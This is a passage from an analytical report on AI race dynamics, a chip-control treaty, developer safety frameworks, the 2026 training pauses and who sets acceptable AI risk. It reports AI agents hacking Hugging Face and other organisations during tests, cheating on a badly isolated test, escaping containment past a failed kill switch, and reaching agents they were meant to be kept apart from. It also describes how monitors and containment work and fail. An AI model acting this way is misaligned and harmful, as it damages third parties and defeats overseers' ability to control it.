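China has criticized American warnings but has been willing to talk. When Amodei proposed pacing in September, its foreign ministry's spokesman called the warnings fearmongering. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed later that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), which suggests Beijing hopes for more from it than safety.

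Under a plan described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US and China would share testing methods and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither measure would slow development, but shared tests could help the two countries reach similar estimates of the danger. This matters because one country can start a race if it is confident that the danger is low.

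Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to China's state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The two governments have agreed that people should stay in control, which is easy to say, but they have not agreed to slow AI development.

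### A treaty that limits training

In an assurance game, inspectors mainly have to reassure each side that the other has slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat if it could, so inspectors also have to catch cheating early enough for someone to punish it. AI makes both tasks difficult, because a data centre that trains a forbidden model may look much like one that serves customers. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI.

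Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement that tries to overcome this by controlling chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these main rules:

1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs.
2. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs are free.
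3. Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Members prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

The first limit is strict, at about a quarter of the training used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones as large as R1.

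Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. The United States and China could also check on each other independently. Against countries that refused to join, the coalition could use export controls and sanctions, and disrupt their projects if necessary.

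The chip limit is so low because of how much computing a few chips can do. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. To train a model a hundred times above the upper threshold in 100 days, a cheat would need about 12,000 chips, which would cost roughly $375 million at the same price. Many governments could afford that, but 12,000 chips would be much harder to hide than sixteen.

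The agreement would have large drawbacks. Scher and colleagues admit that it would mean giving up useful AI and America's technological lead, would hurt the industry and financial markets, and might expose secrets to inspectors. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will for it, and suggest introducing it in stages.

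Its weakest point is the ban on research. If better methods kept halving the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, then after four years a legal training run could do as much as one 64 times larger does today. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits or stop people from finding better methods. Research is harder to monitor than chips because a new idea may need only a few researchers and a small experiment. Interviews and whistleblowers would help, but they might not expose a secret government project whose staff believed in it.

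### Chips that run models but cannot train them

Scher and colleagues also want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant devices that reveal whether a chip is training a model or running one. A stricter approach would be to make chips that can only run models. Customers could then keep using AI while inspectors concentrate on the chips that can train models.

Such a chip could exploit the differences between training a model and running it. Training repeatedly changes a model's weights, and large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange these changes very quickly. Running a finished model doesn't change its weights and usually needs fast connections among far fewer chips. A manufacturer could therefore limit how quickly a chip communicates with others, or make it accept only weights that an authority has approved.

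Data centres would have to replace or closely monitor their existing chips, and companies could no longer freely move the same chips between customers and research. Requiring approved weights would also give somebody the power to decide which models people may run. Slower connections would avoid that, but they might make the largest models more expensive to run.

The weakest point is that modern training involves running the model a great deal. Developers often improve a model by letting it attempt many problems and then adjusting its weights to favour the successful attempts. If the attempts used 80 per cent of the compute, a cheat could run them on permitted chips and would need a hidden cluster only a fifth as large. The permitted chips are supposed to prevent recursive self-improvement, but they could also run AI agents that search for better training methods, so it might continue partly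 on those chips.

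## What risk have AI developers accepted, and what has made them stop?

No treaty or special chip restrains AI developers yet, so most of their limits are self-imposed. Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do if a model had them. In 2026 several companies stopped work they had planned, though not always because of these frameworks.

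### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks have the same four steps:

1. The company sets capability thresholds.
2. It tests new models to see whether any has reached one.
3. If a model has, the company must put certain safeguards in place before it releases the model, and sometimes before it develops the model further.
4. Somebody at the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

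OpenAI went through all four in August 2026 with its model Astra. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two capability levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, and needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

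Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well again, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then set it to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had, and OpenAI released the model two days later with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

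OpenAI based this decision on several layers of protection. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 per cent of their requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would work about 59 per cent of the time. The other layers, including automatic classifiers and extra limits on suspicious accounts, have to stop the attacks that the model doesn't refuse.

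OpenAI also built a test from the hardest exercises its agents had faced in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of the runs, and Astra never did. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of runs. By the statistical rule of three, even a hundred runs without an incident would still be compatible with a true rate of 3 per cent, which is equivalent to about 36 of the 1,200 agents in July.

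OpenAI accepted some risk of severe harm when it released Astra. It concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but did not say what probability of severe harm remained.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's thresholds resemble OpenAI's. In 2025, Anthropic's included the ability to help a moderately resourced state develop chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September Google added lower levels to track, so that it would notice when a model was approaching some of these thresholds.

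| | Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | OpenAI (2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is any limit a probability of harm? | No | No | No |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal review councils |
| What happens if safeguards are missing? | A published account of the risk; a delay only in some circumstances | No release at High; limits on development too at Critical | No release until a council accepts the case for safety |
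| Can a rival's conduct loosen the rule? | Yes | Yes, after a public announcement | Yes |

The frameworks contain some numbers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It would call a model Critical for self-improvement if the model helped produce a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. These figures measure the severity of harm or the speed of progress, not the probability of harm, so a regulator could not compare them with the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

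Everyone who makes these decisions works for the company or sits on its board. OpenAI has the most independent arrangement on paper, since the committee belongs to the board of the foundation that controls the company. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the internal safety group, so it is unclear when a review is required.

All three companies have reserved the right to loosen their commitments if rivals are less careful. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google's text was looser, with its adoption of the rules possibly depending on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If every framework has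 such a clause, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them. OpenAI did not rely on its clause for Astra and instead defended the release by describing the safeguards.

A company may also have more than one set of safety rules. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53, and fears that companies will submit one document to the government and follow another. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. Having two documents isn't evidence of bad faith, since a company may want to promise more than a law requires. But the stricter promises may then be in the document that nobody can enforce, which gives outsiders less reason to rely on them.

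### Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic made one of the clearest promises to pause of any large developer. If its models became dangerous faster than it could protect against them, it would stop training more powerful ones until its safeguards caught up. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but Anthropic would still consult governments first.

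Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. The change allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer put the world at serious risk by passing a threshold, or being about to pass one, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

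Another promise lapsed in May 2025. In 2023, Anthropic, whose policy sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL), had promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having done everything it had promised for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", that it had changed the system in October 2024, and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. The current policy did define those thresholds, but it lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

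Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of that promise, the company committed to publishing regular reports on its models' risks and a "roadmap" of its planned safety work.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had often been too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not adopted the rules it had hoped its example would encourage. A single company probably could not provide some of the safeguards needed for the most capable models, such as protection against theft by the strongest states. Careless developers would set the pace if only the careful ones stopped. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors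 were advancing quickly.

The newsletter Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that the change showed methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He liked the emphasis on public reports, but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

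Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is stronger than its argument about imprecise tests. Imprecise tests are a reason to stop earlier, because the company can't tell how close the danger is. The argument about rivals is correct if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But if rivals would slow down once they trusted Anthropic to do the same, giving up the promise made that trust harder to earn. Still, a promise Anthropic did not intend to keep would have been worse, since other people might have relied on it. It is also better for people to learn of the change from a published policy than in the middle of an emergency.

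### The restraints of 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic unilaterally held back a training run, and by then OpenAI had stopped work several times. Much of the delayed or stopped work was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results. The table includes Google's limited release of a new model, which restricted access rather than development.

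| Company and start | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Attack on Hugging Face | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | Varied | Each run had to meet new controls |
| OpenAI, after the attack | Same | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger environments and wider monitoring |
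| OpenAI, after the attack | Same, and Astra's abilities | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Astra work that fell short of the new security standard | Much of it still paused on 18 August | Meeting the standard |
| Anthropic, by August | Its models had hacked three organisations during tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments | Several weeks for the environments | Unclear |
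| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | Meeting its safety standards |
| Google, 30 September | Safety concerns | Public release of Gemini 4 Argon | No date given | Feedback from testers |
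| Anthropic, November | None; a precaution | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Satisfaction with security and alignment |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | None; a precaution | Use of a new frontier model in capability research | 14 days per model | The calendar |

The entry for Anthropic's evaluations comes from its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the post followed a review of 141,000 test runs in which the company found the three break-ins.

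Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown, but he said in September that Meta had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

### How the September pause ended

News reports disagreed about what caused OpenAI's September pause in training. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked the pause to an escape on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and OpenAI's kill switch failed. The dates support TechSpot's account. Training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training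 after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that this was 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have begun on 20 September, the day of the escape.

OpenAI repaired the filter and also moved frontier training into environments with no live internet access. It set agents to test these environments, and they escaped, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were meant to be separated from. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed work. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our ...".

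That sentence is about as close as OpenAI has come to stating the risk it accepts in training. OpenAI will proceed if an escape would be difficult, or if its staff would see one happening. This standard is reasonable for the models of October 2026, provided the staff act on what they see, but it would be weak for a model that could do lasting damage in the first few minutes of an escape.

Outsiders could not judge OpenAI's decision to resume training when the company made it. OpenAI announced on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not checked OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they had found.

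Competitors did not wait. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. On 30 September Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, but kept it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). 24ur's *Prepameten model umetne inteligence* adds that the American government would have access first, and compares this with Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to a few trusted organisations. Two weeks later, Google described Argon's safeguards in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

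Such a model takes longer than 11 days to build, so these launches would have happened anyway. They show that neither rival delayed a launch to match OpenAI's pause, but they are not evidence that the pause made its rivals go faster.

OpenAI kept releasing models too. While it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it published a safety assessment of GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, according to the list on its *Safety* page. Shelving one model was therefore a much smaller sacrifice than halting all releases would have been. Holding back only Astra may also have been the right choice, if the other models stayed within their instructions more reliably.

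### Incidents and thresholds

Of the ten restraints in the table, only the August halt to some Astra work came directly from a threshold a company had set in advance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Evidence about Astra also helped delay the largest RL run. OpenAI's other training pauses and Anthropic's suspensions followed an attack or an escape.

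The thresholds missed the July attack because they did not measure what made it possible. The model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity but not Critical. The agents could break into Hugging Face without Critical abilities because their test was badly isolated, they had a reason to cheat and nobody stopped them. In April 2025, more than a year before the attack, OpenAI had listed two of the relevant dangers, long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, for study, but it had not set thresholds for them as it had for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

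OpenAI has since added a different kind of rule, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Monitors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

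The new rule reverses the burden of proof. Under it, the staff who let the test continue after the June alarm would have had to show that the agents' activity was harmless. Because the rule is triggered by what a model does, it may also catch a danger that no capability test was designed to detect. Its weakness is that tired people who have seen many false alarms may get used to dismissing alarms within the half hour.

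The August decision is still the best evidence that a preset threshold can work. Astra had not been involved in the attack, and OpenAI slowed it down because of test results. But OpenAI made that decision less than three weeks after discovering that its agents had hacked another company, when politicians and journalists were watching closely. Nobody can know whether it would have interpreted the same results as cautiously without the attack and the scrutiny.

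### What the stops cost

OpenAI says that its new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it hasn't published a total cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of its size.

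Lost time probably mattered more. The two-week pause and the 11-day pause total 25 days, about a third of the time between 20 July, when OpenAI realised its agents were responsible, and 1 October. Some research continued throughout, so the company lost less than a third of its progress.

The permanent safeguards may slow development more than either pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used to run the models it monitors. A company with a fixed number of chips, all used for monitored work, would do one-sixth less work, the equivalent of losing 61 days a year. OpenAI's true loss is lower, because much of its compute goes to work that doesn't need these monitors. But the calculation suggests that people who want to slow frontier AI should give as much attention to everyday safety requirements as to pauses, because a requirement slows a company and provides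 protection for as long as it lasts.

The effect of Anthropic's delay is harder to estimate. Lotz reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up nearly half its lead. Anthropic also makes more progress in six weeks than it used to. If its speed has doubled in a year, the delay equals about 12 weeks at the old pace. But its smaller research projects continue, and their findings may help it make up some of the time when the large run begins.

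Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 technical staff, including senior team leaders, to safety work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. In Gan's model, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of later danger. At that rate, six weeks would remove about 12 per cent. The staff transfers could raise that figure, and they may last well beyond January.

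The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. Mynavi News reports that it is a trial, and that Anthropic will still use a new model for safety and security research during the wait if it has found the model safe for internal use. The wait is therefore a small version of the shift from capability research to safety research that the AI Futures Project recommended. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He can fairly say that a company would lose too much by adopting that alone, but the difference gives some idea of how much longer a wait he thinks safety needs than competition allows.

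### Whether the limits held

Developers kept to their limits in 2026 better than Anthropic's policy change in February might have suggested. OpenAI shelved a strong model that it had planned to release in October. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had new investors to please. Amodei thinks Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do what its mission required.

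OpenAI kept to its threshold for Astra but had a lot of freedom in deciding what that meant. Under the 2025 framework, it was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it wrote new security requirements, paused the Astra work that didn't meet them, and let the rest continue. OpenAI could fairly reply that on 7 August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and that writing new requirements was exactly what the framework required. But OpenAI itself set the requirements and decided when it had met them, and it released the model 27 days after raising the alarm.

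Companies can also change a limit before it binds them. Anthropic did this in 2024, 2025 and 2026. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and now deals with it through other policies. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, as its models were approaching the highest level. Rewriting the framework need not weaken it, and OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring and introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. But a company that can quickly improve its rules after an attack can also quickly relax them once people have lost interest.

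OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop work on any system it is "unable to sufficiently safeguard". So far, it has always found within a few weeks that it could safeguard its training well enough to continue. This may be because its engineers worked hard on problems they could solve, or because the company was unwilling to stop for long. Short pauses are consistent with both explanations. A problem that took a year to solve would be a much harder test of the promise, but no developer has yet admitted to facing one that serious.

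In January, Anthropic will judge for itself whether its security and alignment work is good enough to start the run. If it postpones again while rivals release stronger models, that will be good evidence that a voluntary limit can survive competition. If it starts on time, people outside the company will need its embedded evaluators to tell them whether the work was really finished.

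## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Anthropic's staff and shareholders will share the profits if its next training run goes well, but most of the people who suffer if it goes badly wrong will never have owned a share or agreed to the run.

A developer's interests can differ widely from everyone else's. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a new model would earn its developer $100 billion but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. If we value each life at $10 million, as Jones did for Americans, the expected loss to eight billion people is $8 trillion, or eighty times the profit. The developer's 10,000 employees bear only $10 million of that loss, so a company that considered only itself would go ahead.

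### Imposing risk on other people

In a 2003 article, "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance", the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that people have a right not to be endangered by others. On its own, this right would forbid driving, because every driver slightly endangers pedestrians. Hansson therefore allows exposing someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians put up with some danger from cars, and in return they can drive, call an ambulance and buy food delivered by lorry.

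Hansson rejects the simpler rule that a risk is acceptable whenever total benefits exceed total harms. That rule would let a factory poison a village if enough customers saved a few pence each. Under his test, the factory's owners would have to show that the arrangement was good for the villagers too.

Frontier AI passes this test more easily for some people than for others. An office worker in Chicago who uses AI every day gets some benefit in return for the risk. A farmer in Malawi without internet access faces the same chance of extinction and has so far received almost nothing. She may have more to gain in the long run, as Bostrom argues about the poor, but only if the cures reach her. No developer is required to make sure they do. If Hansson is right, sharing the benefits is part of what would make the risk permissible, even if the model does well in safety tests.

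His test doesn't settle who should judge whether the system works to the farmer's advantage. Andreessen and Yudkowsky would both answer for her, but they would give opposite answers.

Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would give each of them a veto. If all eight billion people could veto AI development, and each had only a one in a million chance of doing so, about 8,000 would. The same rule would let a few objectors stop most airports, power lines and vaccine factories, and would let a patient hoping for a cure veto a ban on AI. Elected legislatures are the usual compromise, since people who lose a vote have at least had a say. This compromise is weaker for AI than for an airport, because most people exposed to the risk can't vote in California, where several leading AI companies are based.

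In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for this, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*.

### What the public wants

Opinion polls are a cheap substitute for asking everyone. Several appeared in the autumn of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's first essay on pacing. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Public First, a polling company, questioned people in six countries for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a third poll, conducted by YouGov. A 2025 poll comes from the Future of Life Institute,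 which campaigns for restraint.

| Sponsor and date | Sample | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press and NORC, September 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast, at about the right speed, or too slowly | 64, 27 and 8 per cent |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the US | AI is advanced enough and needs a pause, or work on stronger models should continue | Pause: 45 to 51 per cent. Continue: 31 to 40 per cent |
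| CBS News, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Options that included slowing down and stopping completely | Most would slow down; very few would stop |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Options that included no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 64 per cent chose one of these two |

About half of the people in Politico's poll favoured a pause, but in the same week CBS found hardly any Americans who wanted to stop completely. People probably hadn't changed their minds in three days. In Politico's poll, people who wanted AI to go more slowly had to choose between "pause" and "continue", and may well have chosen the pause. In CBS's poll, they could choose "slow down" instead. The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent similarly combines people who would welcome superhuman AI if it were safe with people who never want it.

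Mentioning a rival also affects how people answer. Among Americans who voted for Trump in 2024, 44 per cent supported a pause and 40 per cent opposed it. But when Public First asked about international competition, nearly half of them thought the United States should not fall behind even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Both answers can be sincere, because the first question didn't mention what China would do.

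Questions about priorities are easier to answer, because people can call everything important. About eight in ten Americans told the Associated Press that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most also wanted the government to protect workers, limit environmental harm and promote economic growth. Only about half considered technological innovation that important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

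In Politico's poll, an average of 12 per cent of people thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and at least 55 per cent in each country saw at least a moderate risk of extinction. These answers show how large people think the danger is, but not how much danger they would accept. Since no country had more than 51 per cent in favour of a pause, some people must have seen at least a moderate risk and still not chosen a pause. To find out what they would tolerate, a pollster would have to ask about a specific trade, such as a given chance of catastrophe for a given number of extra years of life. Häggström expects people to find that question mad.

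The polls are good evidence that most Americans would like a slower pace, but they give little support to any particular policy and can't be used to set a numerical risk threshold.

### Who sets the limit now

A government could write its own limit into law, but so far the main laws on frontier AI leave the developer to propose one.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The part on safety works roughly like this:

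1. The company identifies systemic risks, which must include chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. It writes its own criteria for when each risk is acceptable, with levels that depend mainly on what a model can do, and leaves a margin for error.
3. It goes ahead only if the risks meet those criteria.
4. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office.

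The AI Office can object, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or order it to withdraw a model from the European market. If a company's criteria allowed a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe a year, officials would probably call this unacceptable, but the law contains no lower figure for them to cite. They would have to argue that the criteria were unreasonable, and the company would know much more about its model than they did.

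California's SB 53 leaves even more to the developer. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model poses such a risk. They must also follow their published frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, which can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that followed a lax framework would therefore be less likely to be fined than one that fell slightly short of a strict framework.

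The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court could have decided what was unreasonable. The governor and legislature dropped that rule from the final law, which takes effect in January 2027. The final law is much closer to California's and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois has also adopted a frontier safety law, SB 315.

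The voluntary White House accord adds outside auditors to check whether a company has followed its controls, but the company still chooses how much risk those controls should allow.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November would give more of this decision to officials. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and UA.News set out his principles for a federal law:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the danger before it trained a frontier model or used one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. It could show sensitive details only to evaluators or regulators.
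2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control dangers and try to break the company's protections against theft. The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit the outside evaluators Amodei proposed in September. He compares them to bank supervisors.
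4. **A speed limit.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards a company needs at each. It could block a model that lacked them even if the model posed no imminent danger.

The fifth principle is the most important for risk tolerance because it would move the decision about what counts as adequate protection from developers to the agency. Amodei prefers this rule to a limit on compute. He also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

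The fourth principle has received more attention, but it may have less effect than it seems to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, add its waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's current 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. If the delay kept growing at the same rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months for each AI model.

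Somebody would also have to decide when the waiting period starts and which models it covers. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers a fairly complete answer. The developer first judges whether its model is strong enough for the rule to apply, and faces a penalty if it wrongly says no. If the rule applies, the developer starts the waiting period by sending an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the model. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early to deal with a particular incident, and a public body then confirms or revokes the decision. These rules give an outsider something to check, whereas at present nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when it meant to start its postponed run or when its 14-day waits begin, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains.

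### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, appeared a few hours after Amodei's essay. They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

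This adds a reason for restraint that most safety tests don't cover. If Altman and Brockman are right, society might want to refuse a model even if its developer could prove that it does exactly what people intend.

But the proposal doesn't explain how society would decide. UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't describe the government's role or any penalty for companies that break the rules. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. He had been more definite at the United Nations Security Council in September. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he said that developers should not train an AI system unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. OpenAI's position would be close to Amodei's fifth principle if a public body judged that case, but little would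 change if OpenAI judged it.

Altman and Pachocki had already called in June for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Such a body could at least represent the farmer in Malawi, but no government has yet offered to create one.

| | Who sets the acceptable risk? | Who checks? | Can anyone block a model? |
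|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, subject to review | The AI Office | Yes, from the European market |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | State officials, mainly through published documents and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | A new state office | No |
| White House accord | The developer | An outside auditor | No |
| Amodei's principles | A federal agency | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Yes, even before training |
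| OpenAI's proposal | "Society" | Not stated | Not stated |

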